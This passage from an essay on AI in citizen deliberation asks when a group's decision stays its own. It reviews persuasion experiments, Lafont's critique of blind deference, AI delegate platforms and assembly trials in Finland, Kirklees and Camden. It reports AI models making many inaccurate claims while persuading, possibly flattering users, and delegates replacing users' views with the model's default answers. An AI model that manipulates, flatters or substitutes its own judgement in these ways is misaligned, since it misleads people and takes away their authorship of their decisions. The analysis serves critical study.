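If a full record of the residents' evening showed who first suggested each idea, the same entry could mean quite different things.

| What happened | Who suggested it first | Is it substitution? |
|---|---|---|
| The night worker explains his problem and the AI suggests a parking strip, as nearly any facilitator would have | The AI | No, because his need led to the idea |
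| The AI suggests a community orchard, which it suggests to most groups, and the residents would have been equally happy with allotments or a playground | The AI | Probably |
| The AI suggests the orchard, and the residents compare it with allotments and a playground and prefer it | The AI | No, because they made the choice themselves |
| One resident suggests a playground and another suggests allotments, and the AI keeps bringing up only the playground | A resident | Probably, if the group would have accepted either |

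If an idea came from the AI, that is therefore a reason to look further. Its origin is stronger evidence of substitution if the same AI gives the same idea to groups with different needs, because the idea then depends little on what the members said. The evidence is stronger still if the idea reaches the final text almost unchanged and the group never discussed an alternative. It is weaker if members asked for suggestions, rewrote them or turned some down, as the French citizens did with the carbon tax. Whether the AI argued fairly for the idea is a separate question.

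Every idea in the playground example came from a resident, but this proves little, because the AI still settled which one the group adopted. A record that lists only the successful ideas would not show the AI's influence. To be useful, it also has to include the allotments, when people stopped talking about them, and who moved the conversation on.

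## Persuasion, reasons and the ability to decide unaided

If the AI turned the residents against housing by showing them maps of real floods, the new view would be their own, but most people would say the AI had tricked them if it made the floods up. A record of who first suggested the parking strip would not show whether the AI argued for it fairly.

Influence leaves a decision the group's own when it gives members reasons they can weigh and reject. Philosophers usually call this persuasion, and they call it manipulation when the influence bypasses a person's judgement. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes the danger to autonomy as influence that deceives people or bypasses their rational capabilities. An AI can do this without intending anything, in at least four ways.

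| Route | Why members can't weigh it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden selection | They never see the reasons that the AI left out | A second source with a different slant |
| False claims | They weigh something untrue | Sources that someone at the table opens |
| Volume | They hear more claims than anyone could check | A limit on the number of claims |
| Deference | They accept a claim because of where it came from | Having to give the reason in their own words |

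People also do these things to one another. Chairs choose what information members see, planners get figures wrong, and lobbyists give committees more paper than they can read. False claims are the least clear case of a decision ceasing to be the group's own, because the nine members who misread the traffic figures still made their own decision to build the car park that ended up half empty. Much the same is true when an AI makes an honest mistake. It is different if a developer has trained the system to make whatever claims persuade people, true or not, because the members' beliefs then depend on what the developer wanted and hardly at all on the facts about the site.

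### Two panels with the same answer

Two hypothetical panels of nine people hear the same AI argue for building housing instead of a park, and both vote unanimously for housing. A neighbour then asks each panel why it turned down the park. Members of panel A reply that there is already a park five minutes away, that rents are driving families out, and that they would reconsider if the ground turned out to be contaminated. Members of panel B reply that the AI looked at everything and recommended housing.

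Panel B may have been sensible to trust the AI if its advice on forty other sites had turned out well. But that record would have supported a park just as well if the AI had recommended one. Like the society that accepts rule by its elders, panel B made its own decision to rely on the AI but left the choice of housing to the AI.

Panel A's fluency does not show that its reasons are its own either, since the choice-blindness experiments found people arguing coherently for answers they had never given. A harder test is to tell both panels that one of the reasons, the rent figures, was wrong. Members of panel A should be able to say how much that matters, while panel B has to go back and ask the AI. If panel A sticks to housing no matter which reasons are removed, its members were probably reciting them.

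People can hear an explanation without evaluating it. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an experiment on moral decisions, an AI's bare answers had little influence, but answers with reasons produced about as much conformity as a human majority did. The paper concludes that people who saw the reasons genuinely updated their views. But they also described the model as unbiased, rational and ethically literate, whereas people who saw only its answers dismissed it as a "soulless machine". The explanations may have worked partly by making the AI look competent. If so, some of the people who changed their minds were closer to panel B than to panel A.

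### What a nine-minute conversation can do

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments on AI and political opinion, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In these experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average version of the AI moved people 9.4 points. For one model, GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

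Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than half a point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence did much more, making it 27 per cent more persuasive than telling it simply to be as persuasive as possible. Conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word written message. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

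*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI with real campaign material in the United States. Conversations with four models raised the share of people who would let illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college tuition by 20.3 percentage points on average, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The video lasted a minute at most and could not respond to viewers, so the comparison shows that AI can be more persuasive than what campaigns commonly use, but not that it would be more persuasive than a well-informed neighbour given the same nine minutes as the AI. The researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards, when the effect was probably at its largest.

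### More claims, more of them false

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and rated 81 per cent of them as accurate. They did this with a language model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers then estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions.

| | Average version | Most persuasive version |
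|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Shift among people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives roughly one false claim per conversation for the average version and between six and seven for the most persuasive one.

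The models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to come from their false claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across conditions, models that made more claims persuaded more people, and each extra claim went with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Inaccuracy looks like a side effect of making so many claims. For the residents, the volume of claims is therefore at least as serious a concern as lying. Twenty-two claims in nine minutes is about one every 25 seconds, and someone who changes her mind at that pace has heard many reasons but had little time to weigh them. In Chen, Kalla and Le's first experiment, the typical participant wrote 68 words and the AI wrote 614.

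The pattern is not universal. Chen, Kalla and Le gave their models the same instruction to use information, and it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points. A council therefore can't judge whether an AI is safe just by checking whether it was told to use a lot of facts.

### From one listener to nine

All these models were set up to persuade, whereas a facilitator would be instructed not to. That instruction may help less than hoped. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that spoken conversations with an AI shifted people's opinions even when it had no instruction to persuade them.

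Hewitt and colleagues looked at whether shifts of this kind are good or bad. They had 4,088 people in the United States discuss policy proposals with one of six models, then compared the changes in opinion with those in Deliberative Polls. In this method, developed by Fishkin, a random sample answers questions, studies balanced briefings, talks in small groups, questions competing experts and answers again. Across 65 proposals, the chats tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had. A control group that chatted about travel showed no such pattern.

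This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers accept that two processes can shift opinion in the same direction by different means. Panel B would pass the test if its AI happened to recommend what a Deliberative Poll would have favoured. One result points to a difference in the process. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the original polls but did not shrink after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which opponents rarely do face to face, but they did not test this explanation.

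One-to-one experiments can show that an AI can shift opinion, roughly how far, and by what means. Whether that shift would change a group's decision depends on how close the vote is. Suppose the nine residents' scores for supporting housing, from 0 to 100, are 8, 18, 28 and so on up to 88. Four of them are above 50. If an AI raises every score by 9.4 points, the resident at 48 moves above 50 and housing wins by five votes to four. If all nine had started below 40, the same shift would not have changed any votes.

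The experiments also leave out the other eight people. In a real meeting, a resident can point out that the flood map is twenty years old and so stop a false claim that would have persuaded each of them separately. Discussion could also make things worse. de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, cite their own experiment, in which a smaller majority was enough to make people conform if it included a language model. And if the same AI has already talked to all nine, nobody may be left to object. A second model might not help much, since Hewitt and colleagues found no overall difference between the six models in how they changed people's views.

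A group decides by voting, which is an action, and persuasion seems to affect actions differently from opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models encouraged 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. In the second of two studies, people who had talked to the AI about the petition were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than those who had discussed something neutral with it. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Arguing from information, the best way to change minds in earlier work, was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

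An AI facilitator could therefore change a result without changing anyone's opinion, for example by getting half-hearted supporters of the park to speak up and vote. Comparing the residents' opinions before and after the meeting would not reveal this. It is less clear whether this takes anything away from the group. A facilitator who encourages everyone equally is doing the job well, but one who encourages only the park's supporters is selecting which reasons the group hears.

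### Lafont's case against blind deference

The philosopher Cristina Lafont would object to panel B even if the AI's advice were excellent. *Democracy without Shortcuts* and Lafont's later replies to critics oppose arrangements that promise better decisions if citizens will only take them on trust. In outline, the argument is this:

1. People govern themselves only if they can see the laws and policies they must obey as their own.
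2. They can do that only if those who decide have to justify the decision to them, and if they can contest it and have some influence over it.
3. To accept a decision without such justification or influence is to defer blindly.
4. Rule by experts requires everyone else to defer blindly, and so does letting a randomly chosen panel decide for the public.
5. So neither arrangement is self-government, however good its decisions are.

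The first premise is too strong if it means that everyone must agree with every law. In *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference* (2020), Goodin points out that complete consensus is unattainable and that people can reasonably take others' views into account in many ways without deferring blindly. Lafont can accept a weaker version of the premise, because in *Defending Democratic Participation Against Shortcuts* (2020) she uses blind deference to mark out "a minimal, necessary condition" for democratic self-government, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement above that minimum.

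The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which explains what people would lack under the deity's perfectly just algorithm. The fourth is partly a factual claim. Experts can publish their reasons and answer questions, and deference to them is then no longer blind. But *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?*, which summarises the argument, notes that a panel chosen by lot bypasses the wider public even when it deliberates well. If panel A's decision binds the whole town, the townspeople may be deferring blindly to nine neighbours who fully understand it. Panel A can at least remedy this by explaining its reasons to them, which panel B cannot do because it can tell them only which software it used.

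### Everyone relies on experts

The obvious objection is that nobody could meet this standard. *The Possibility of Democratic Participation*, Thomas Christiano's response to Lafont, points out that modern societies divide intellectual labour and that citizens often know little about politics. The residents can't survey the drains themselves. If they can rely on a surveyor and the decision is still their own, it seems they could also rely on an AI that is right more often.

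Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, answers critics by separating three senses of blind deference: informational, reflective and political. The residents defer informationally if they accept the AI's estimate of what drainage would cost, reflectively if they also let it decide whether cheaper rents are worth losing a view, and politically if they have no way to refuse its answer. Christiano's point is convincing about informational deference, because refusing to rely on anyone would only make the residents worse informed. It does not support the other two kinds, since no surveyor is an expert on how much the nine should care about one another's rents.

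Even informational deference need not be blind, since people can ask how often the source has been right, who pays for it and whether a rival source agrees. Simply distrusting the source is a poor substitute for these checks. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 people in the United States who disagreed with the consensus among economists on an economic question. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, argued for the consensus and was less persuasive when people had first read a warning about its political bias. The people who read the warning deferred less, but they were discounting the source, and nothing suggests that they weighed its arguments any better.

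### Seven capacities

Members can question an AI only if they can still follow an argument and notice a gap in it. In July 2026, Chwalisz and colleagues described seven such capacities, which they call deliberative muscles because they grow with exercise and weaken without it. For each, they list ways AI could do the work for people and ways it could help people do it themselves.

| Capacity | AI that replaces it | AI that trains it |
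|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Works out a member's position from demographic data | Asks what the member values and where their thinking conflicts |
| Reasoning | Weighs the arguments and presents a conclusion | Sorts the members' own questions for the experts |
| Dialogue | Writes a member's contribution | Privately asks what experience lies behind a view |
| Vulnerability (facing conflict and other people's feelings) | Softens harsh words, or plays the part of people affected | Points out a strong objection that the group has passed over |
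| Collaboration | Tells the group what it said | Drafts a summary for the group to revise |
| Imagination | Describes the future for the group | Finds earlier projects to compare |
| Facilitation | Decides who speaks and for how long | Gives a novice facilitator private hints |

In several rows, the same software could appear in both columns. A model that summarises a discussion replaces collaboration if the group accepts the summary as a finished result, but trains it if the group examines the summary critically. A tool can also move from one column to the other. Shutaro Aoyama, who helped develop the Cartographer app that some Japanese assemblies use for self-reflection, warns of "ventriloquism with good UX", in which an app composes a coherent view for someone and presents it as their own.

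DemocracyNext borrows David Krakauer's distinction between tools that strengthen a skill and tools that replace it. His test is to take the tool away and see whether the skill remains. People who have trained on an abacus can still do arithmetic without it, so the abacus strengthened their skill. A calculator may weaken mental arithmetic but free people for harder mathematics, so replacing a skill is not always a loss. DemocracyNext thinks a group loses almost nothing by giving transcription and translation to AI, and that the loss from having AI write a first summary may be acceptable. It thinks that handing over the task of making sense of the discussion defeats the purpose of the process.

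### What the evidence on skills covers

This is mostly an argument about what is likely to happen. DemocracyNext acknowledges that many of the tools have not been put to Krakauer's test and that it therefore has to reason deductively. It does cite some measurements, including a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues in which even ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading comprehension lowered people's performance once the AI was gone. That is a loss in something close to the reasoning capacity, but it was measured in individuals doing exercises. A drop straight after losing a tool may also be temporary.

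On the other side, DemocracyNext cites research in which members of citizens' assemblies became more tolerant of opposing political views, trusted their fellow citizens more and talked about politics more afterwards. These gains came from deliberating, so people could miss out on them if AI did that work. But the research doesn't show whether an assembly with an AI summariser would produce smaller gains. To find out, researchers could give the AI to a randomly chosen half of the assemblies, then bring everyone back some months later to discuss a new question without it. Judges who don't know which assemblies had the AI would score the reasons people give.

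To keep people in practice, De Jong and colleagues propose that members first form their ideas alone, then use AI to express them clearly, and then have it challenge them before the group meets. The order makes sense, because an idea that someone had before talking to the AI can't have come from it. But they have not tested the proposal, and its middle step has the AI mildly flatter each member's position so that they will defend it harder. If flattery is why the chats in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment failed to bring the parties closer, that step could make members more stubborn when they meet.

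A group surely doesn't have to be able to decide unaided to be the author of a single decision. A panel that needs an interpreter or a surveyor can still be the author of what it decides. But members who can no longer judge the AI's work can no longer reject it for a reason, and every later decision then looks more like panel B's. This weakens the group's collective self-determination, and the loss can build up over many evenings even if the group was, strictly, the author of its decision each time.

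### Is anyone owed a human answer?

Suppose panel A's vote had gone eight to one, with the resident opposite the site voting against. If she asks why she should lose her view and the AI gives her a patient, accurate and complete answer, she might still feel that nobody has answered her.

There is a philosophical case for taking that seriously. Lafont holds that people who impose a decision on someone owe that person a justification, so the eight who outvoted her owe her one. That is hard to give through a machine. If a neighbour tells her that his family needs somewhere to live, he commits himself to that reason. She can hold him to it next year, and he has to live with the result across the street from her. The AI has no stake in the housing and, as Monti argued about language models generally, can't take responsibility for what it claims. DemocracyNext makes a related point, drawing on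 Gillian Stamp's idea that people feel accountable to one another because they depend on one another's judgement. It adds that testimony from people the law had affected was among the most consequential moments of the Irish assembly on abortion, and doubts that a simulation could have had the same effect.

The requirement is only that a member who will be bound by a decision can put her objection to someone who voted for it and get that person's own answer. It doesn't rule out AI facilitators, translators or drafters. Nor does it restrict where people get their reasons or how they prepare. People can still learn from books, whose authors never answer them, and those who would much rather raise a painful subject with software than with eight neighbours can still do so. Nine people can meet the requirement in a few minutes. A group of 8,000 would need spokespeople, and members can't meet it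 in a system where they exchange messages only with the machine.

This is mainly a claim about how members should treat one another, and a group could violate it while still choosing for its own reasons. But it also helps keep the decision the group's own, because a member who has to explain her vote to a neighbour she outvoted will quickly find out whether she has a reason for it or is only repeating the AI's recommendation.

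### Who has to understand

If every member had to understand everything, almost no group would have any decisions of its own. Each of the 150 French citizens had worked on about a fifth of the climate measures and mostly trusted the others on the rest. Requiring only the group as a whole to understand is too weak if one member's understanding is enough. When one engineer on a panel understands the plan and the other eight members follow her, they are relying on her instead of on the AI.

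Members can divide up the work of understanding facts and technical details, provided that those who rely on others could question them and that the chain of reliance doesn't always end at the AI. The group understands the drainage estimate if one resident believes it because another checked it, but nobody understands it if all nine believe it because the AI said so, although they may still have good grounds for trusting it. The judgement that housing matters more than a park can't be divided up in this way. Anyone whose vote is to count as her own contribution needs to know what the group is giving up and to have some reason for preferring what it gets, even one as simple as "My daughter can't afford her rent."

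In practice some members will fall short, as they do in groups without AI. Whether that undermines the group's authorship of the decision depends on whether their votes changed the outcome. Suppose housing wins seven to two, and two of the seven can only cite the AI as their reason. Without those two votes, housing would still win five to two, supported by members who had their own reasons. If housing instead wins five to four with the same two in the majority, it would lose four to three without them, so the decision rests on their deference to the AI.

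## What a group can hand over to an AI and still decide

Committees often have a secretary take the minutes or a surveyor estimate the cost of drains, and their decisions are still considered their own. Handing over a task can be one of the group's own decisions. But residents have not delegated anything to an AI that the council installed without their asking and that they cannot switch off.

### Four conditions for delegation

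A group delegates a task to an AI, as opposed to losing it, when four things are true:

1. The group authorises the handover, knowing that it could keep the task.
2. The group sets the terms, including what the AI should work from and where it must stop.
3. Members can review the result in the time they have, against something other than the AI's own account.
4. Members can take the task back before the result binds them, at a cost they would be willing to pay.

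A majority can usually authorise the handover, as when a committee elects its secretary, but an AI that speaks for one member needs that member's permission. If all four conditions are met, the handover is the group's own act, though the AI's later decisions may not be.

The first two conditions are much the same for every task. The last two depend heavily on what the group hands over.

| Task | Can members review the result? | Can they take the task back? |
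|---|---|---|
| Transcribing | Yes, by playing the recording | Yes, someone takes notes |
| Scheduling | Yes, a clash shows up in their diaries | Yes, at any time |
| Summarising | Partly, if they check the whole as well as their own part | Yes, for an extra half hour |
| Choosing the question | Hardly, because they review it while thinking about the answer | Early on, but few will start again after two hours |
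| Declaring consensus | Not alone, because each member knows only her own mind | Only if someone is willing to break the apparent agreement |

If the AI opens the meeting by asking what kind of park would suit the neighbourhood, the residents can check every later step and still never consider housing. The better the discussion of parks goes, the less likely anyone is to think of housing.

Letting an AI declare consensus can discourage dissent. When the AI writes that everyone seems to agree, a resident with doubts has to contradict eight neighbours to find out whether any of them share her view. A human chair who says "I think we're all agreed" creates the same problem. A show of hands takes ten seconds, so a group gains almost nothing by having the AI declare consensus instead.

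### A machine that already knows the answer

Suppose the council's AI becomes very good at forecasting group decisions. It has interviewed all nine residents, and its sealed forecasts for similar groups have all been correct. On Monday it announces that the nine would choose the park at Thursday's meeting. The council orders the trees and cancels the meeting.

Arguably, the residents lose only the evening they would have spent deciding. They get the park they would have chosen, for the reasons they would have given. The forecast is responsive, because it would have been different if the residents had held different views. It does not seem to be substitution either, because an accurate forecast is not shaped by the machine's own tendencies, and any other accurate machine would have predicted the same park. People already act on forecasts like this. A clerk who knows a committee well may draft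 the minutes before it meets, and nobody minds if the draft turns out to be right.

But the clerk's draft has no force until the committee votes. On Monday, the machine predicts that the residents will hear each other out and conclude that the park matters more than the rents, but nobody has done so yet. Their present views affect the outcome only as evidence for that prediction. The nine have not yet formed the joint intention that Lovett and Zuehl's account of authorship requires.

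Nobody has committed to anything, either. The resident who lives opposite the site cannot ask a neighbour why he outvoted her, because he didn't.

The claim that an accurate machine cannot substitute its own decision for the group's also assumes that the group would reach only one decision. If the residents' preferences form a majority cycle, the machine has to pick an order of voting before it can forecast the outcome. It might instead simulate a hundred meetings with different facilitators and find that the park wins in sixty of them. Announcing the park as the decision would then treat a likely outcome as a settled one, and whoever chose which meetings to simulate would have strongly influenced the result. The claim is strongest for groups like the nine commuters, whose views leave only one acceptable outcome.

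Publishing a forecast can also make it false. Suppose four residents firmly want the park, three firmly want housing, and two dislike being predicted and will vote against whatever the machine announces. If it announces the park, housing wins 5 to 4. If it announces housing, the park wins 6 to 3. Any public forecast would therefore be wrong, although one kept secret until after the vote could be correct.

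The announcement is therefore best understood as a good forecast of a decision that nobody has made. The nine could still use the machine sensibly, for example by agreeing that its forecasts count as decisions on small matters, such as the colour of the benches, unless someone asks for a meeting within a week. That would satisfy all four conditions. But if they used it for everything, they would soon have no recent meetings to check its forecasts against.

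### Delegates that act while their users are away

An AI delegate applies the same idea to one person at a time. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, cite a definition by Jarrett and others on which a delegate represents someone if it reaches the same collective outcome that the person would have reached. Their own system, Habermolt, is a public website where people's AI agents deliberate for them:

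1. The agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of what it learns.
2. At intervals that the user sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those on which it judges that it knows enough. The user can also send it to a particular discussion, and it then interviews them about that topic first.
3. It writes a short opinion on the user's behalf.
4. It ranks the group statements on offer, and it can write a new one if it judges that an important position is missing.
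5. The site combines the rankings by the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses, and displays the winner.

Discussions have no fixed end. When an agent adds a statement, the site places it in the middle of everyone else's ranking until their agents next check the discussion. Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and statements. They can also withdraw an opinion or have the agent rewrite it. A weekly email shows each user the recent action that a language model rates most likely to have misrepresented them.

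In principle, this does well on all four conditions, but only 8 of the 91 users whose hosted agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. Other results make it doubtful that so few did so because the agents were nearly always right. Low and colleagues measured how alike the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same phrase. Agents with longer memories of their users did not write more distinctive opinions.

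Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who sit through an interview may differ from those who don't. Still, the pattern suggests that when an agent has little information about its user, it gives the model's usual answer. Users won't find this out unless they check the agent's opinions. Correcting the agent's memory changes only what it does next, so its earlier opinions stay in their discussions until the user finds and fixes each one.

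### 746 people and their agents

In a larger test, researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago had 746 people in the United States help divide budgets for AI safety among four priorities (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*). Each person went through three processes in random order, with a different topic for each.

| Process | What the person did | Average satisfaction, out of 10 |
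|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argued with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview, after which an agent argued for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview, after which one model wrote the budget | 6.1 |

The researchers report that agents closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 per cent figure is consistent with people's answers to a questionnaire they filled in after each process. By the ratings in the table, the agents closed only a little over half of the satisfaction gap.

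People generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, but their ratings of its accuracy explained almost none of their preference for speaking themselves. One said they "had no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". This suggests that people can value taking part even when someone else would have put their case correctly, which also applies to the forecasting machine.

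People's views also change when they take part in a discussion. Their own preferred budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points after a direct discussion, compared with 13.9 after an agent spoke for them. Some of that movement may be people giving slightly different numbers when asked again. The rest is a problem for any delegate, because it argues from the views its user gave in an interview, and those views may be about to change.

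None of the study's processes included a discussion among several people. When asked to imagine one, participants were evenly split on whether they would prefer it to using agents.

The same researchers ran 5,947 discussions among agents representing invented people, to find out what gives a delegate influence. They measured how close the group's final budget *g* came to the budget *p* that the person wanted:

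similarity = 100 − ½ × (|*p*₁ − *g*₁| + |*p*₂ − *g*₂| + |*p*₃ − *g*₃| + |*p*₄ − *g*₄|).

Someone who wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and gets an equal split scores 80. Scores were higher when people told their agents to write more, to cooperate less or to state their preferences in numbers, and when the agent spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on four other companies' models, and agents running on Mistral Large had less.

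Two neighbours with the same views could therefore have unequal influence because one pays for a better model or tells it to be stubborn. Human groups have stubborn members too, but the others can see who they are and allow for it. If people learn that stubbornness works, they all have a reason to ask their models for it. Eighty per cent of the participants were moderately or extremely worried about people manipulating the system in this way.

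### Groups of agents that agree too much

Earlier in the same project, Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 discussions in which agents drafted policies instead of budgets. The agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. They represented invented people, so there was no human result to compare with theirs.

In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used records of 100 human groups working on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people decide which of four cards they must turn over to test a rule. For each participant, Shao created an agent that started from the answer the person had given before the discussion. The agents then held the discussion again.

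Counting agreement fairly turned out to be difficult. By the simplest count, all members of a human group ended with the same answer in 24 per cent of groups. But about a fifth of the people never posted a message, and one silent member with an old answer is enough to spoil a consensus. In the 45 groups where everyone spoke, the comparison came out like this:

| Who deliberated | Groups in full agreement |
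|---|---|
| People | 51.1% |
| Agents, ordinary chat mode | 85.2% |
| Agents, reasoning mode | 95.6% |

The agents' agreement did not depend on finding the truth. When Shao replaced the familiar letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 74 per cent of the reasoning groups agreed on a wrong answer.

When Shao stopped the agents from seeing one another's messages, the reasoning agents still all gave the same answer in 91 per cent of groups. Each had apparently worked the puzzle out afresh and reached the same answer because they were copies of one model. In the main experiment, only 17.1 per cent of the reasoning agents' final answers matched the answer of the person they stood for. For a delegate, this would be a clear case of substitution, since the model's answer replaces the member's.

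Because the puzzle has a correct solution, an agent has some reason to drop an answer it can see is wrong, but that reason doesn't apply to a preference for housing. Shao also reports that agents agreed too little on a subjective task. The puzzle result is therefore good evidence that simulated groups can behave differently from people, but it does not establish that nine delegates would agree on a park too quickly.

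People who are absent from a meeting cannot authorise a delegate. *The Empty Chair*, a 2025 paper, describes an assembly that used AI characters to voice perspectives missing from the room. One facilitator said the tool helped members go deeper into perspectives "that they totally missed", though the facilitators also mentioned discomfort about the mix of realism and fiction. A facilitator advised telling members plainly that the exercise is there to help them empathise. Used this way, the character is closer to a briefing than to a representative, and nobody has to pretend that the missing people took part.

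### Finland's assembly on energy

Assemblies that have used AI have mostly given it more modest work. In January and February 2025, 54 people from across Finland met for six days, two of them online, to recommend how the state should guide households' energy use. *Tekoäly puntaroivan kansalaiskeskustelun tukena* (Jäske, Leino and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation by the University of Turku researchers involved, describes what the organisers used ChatGPT-4o for and what the members could do about it.

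| Material | What ChatGPT did | What members could do |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing on the national climate plan | Cut it to about 500 words, which researchers then supplemented | Question experts |
| Questions on the energy system, day one | Turned all the groups' questions into nine | Listen as the host put them to the experts |
| Questions on energy advice, day three | Reduced each group's questions to two | Choose which to ask first |
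| Facts about the energy system | Condensed 27 to ten at most | Rewrite them and vote for eight |
| Recommendations | Sorted more than 120 under headings | Merge, rewrite and vote, keeping 22 |

The AI wrote the questions on days one and three, and the groups wrote their own on day two, which allows a rough comparison. Members rated the usefulness of the questions at 7.9 out of 10 on day one, 5.6 on day two and 4.4 on day three. They described the AI's later questions as too general, and one word that came up was "kilttejä", meaning well-behaved. The AI cannot fully explain the decline, because ratings had already fallen on day two, when the members wrote the questions, and the topics had become more specific by day three.

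Members rated the questions highest on day one, but the organisers noticed that the AI had left out the critical ones that day. Someone had asked whether Finland had to belong to the electricity exchange and what would happen if it left, but the experts never heard the question. The AI also dropped questions beginning with "why". After day two, by contrast, the experts said that the members had put them in a tight spot.

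The AI's instructions may partly explain why it dropped these questions. They described the members as ordinary citizens with no prior knowledge of energy policy and asked for the questions that best captured their "information needs". A challenge to an expert is not obviously an information need, so a human assistant with the same instructions might have dropped the same questions. But nine human assistants would probably not have written nearly identical questions for nearly every group, as the AI did on day three.

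The later stages went better because members could change what the AI gave them. They rewrote the facts, and fact-checkers then found only one that needed correcting. But the members had too little time for the rewriting, and the moderators rated how finished the facts were that evening at 3.6 out of 10. Members voted on the recommendations one by one and then approved the whole statement unanimously.

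The University of Turku's published statement, *Energia aiheisen kansalaiskokouksen kannanotto* (2025), describes its facts and recommendations as entirely the participants' work and mentions that AI grouped the preliminary facts. Jäske and colleagues report that AI also condensed those facts. The members' rewriting still gives them a strong claim to the text, but the statement gives readers an incomplete account of where the wording came from.

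At the end, members rated the AI's usefulness at 6.7 out of 10 and were undecided about whether assemblies should use more or less AI. The evaluation had no second assembly for comparison. In *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, Jäske, Kulha and colleagues describe a spring 2026 follow-up with about 400 students that randomly varied whether groups used AI for learning and for bringing viewpoints together.

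### Kirklees, with and without an assistant

*AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action* (Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby, 2026) reports a study with a comparison group in Ravensthorpe, in the Kirklees district of northern England. The researchers held two three-hour meetings a week apart in April 2026. The community centre recruited 29 people, mostly women of Pakistani background, a group that climate policymakers seldom hear from. The first meeting had no AI, and at the second each table could consult a chatbot that drew on scientific, national, regional and council documents.

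The members decided when to use the AI. One would say "Shall we ask AI?", and a human facilitator would type in the question and read out the answer. The members were free to reject the AI's answers, and this mattered because one answer called Ravensthorpe a suburb and then a rural area.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 14 | 15 |
| Proposals | 24 | 18 |
| Average quality, first council officer's score out of 10 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
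| Satisfaction with the meeting, out of 6 | 5.4 | 5.5 |

Two climate officers from the council and an academic scored the proposals without knowing which meeting had produced them. All three preferred those from the meeting with AI, by an average of about 37 per cent, largely because that meeting produced few very weak proposals. But there was only one meeting of each kind, so the difference could also come from the participants, or from facilitators who had practised the week before.

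One of the officers' scoring criteria was whether a proposal was feasible in Kirklees, and the chatbot could draw on the council's own policies. Better proposals would score well, but so would proposals closer to what the council already had in mind. A group that wants the council to act may welcome the chatbot's help, but a group that wants it to change direction has more reason to be careful.

Some members of the AI group rated their own knowledge of climate change lower after the meeting than before. Spaiser and colleagues suggest that using the assistant may lead people to trust their lived experience less, and the facilitators shared this worry. Recognizing the gaps in one's knowledge can be useful, but not if a resident stops mentioning which street floods because the chatbot's answers left it out.

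A trial called Waves in the London borough of Camden gave software part of the facilitator's job. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, a blog post by one of the organisers, describes 41 residents discussing adult social care over three online sessions. A trained facilitator ran some of the conversations. In the others, residents ran the conversation themselves and the software prompted anyone who had not spoken. Between 83 and 93 per cent felt they had opportunities to share their views in the self-run sessions, but one participant reported that two others "hardly said a word". Several people found ten or fifteen minutes without a facilitator too long.

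### Who controls the facilitator?

None of these three projects reports that members chose the software or wrote its instructions. Members of ordinary assemblies also depend on human facilitators they did not hire. But a group that cannot make these choices about its AI needs to know who does.

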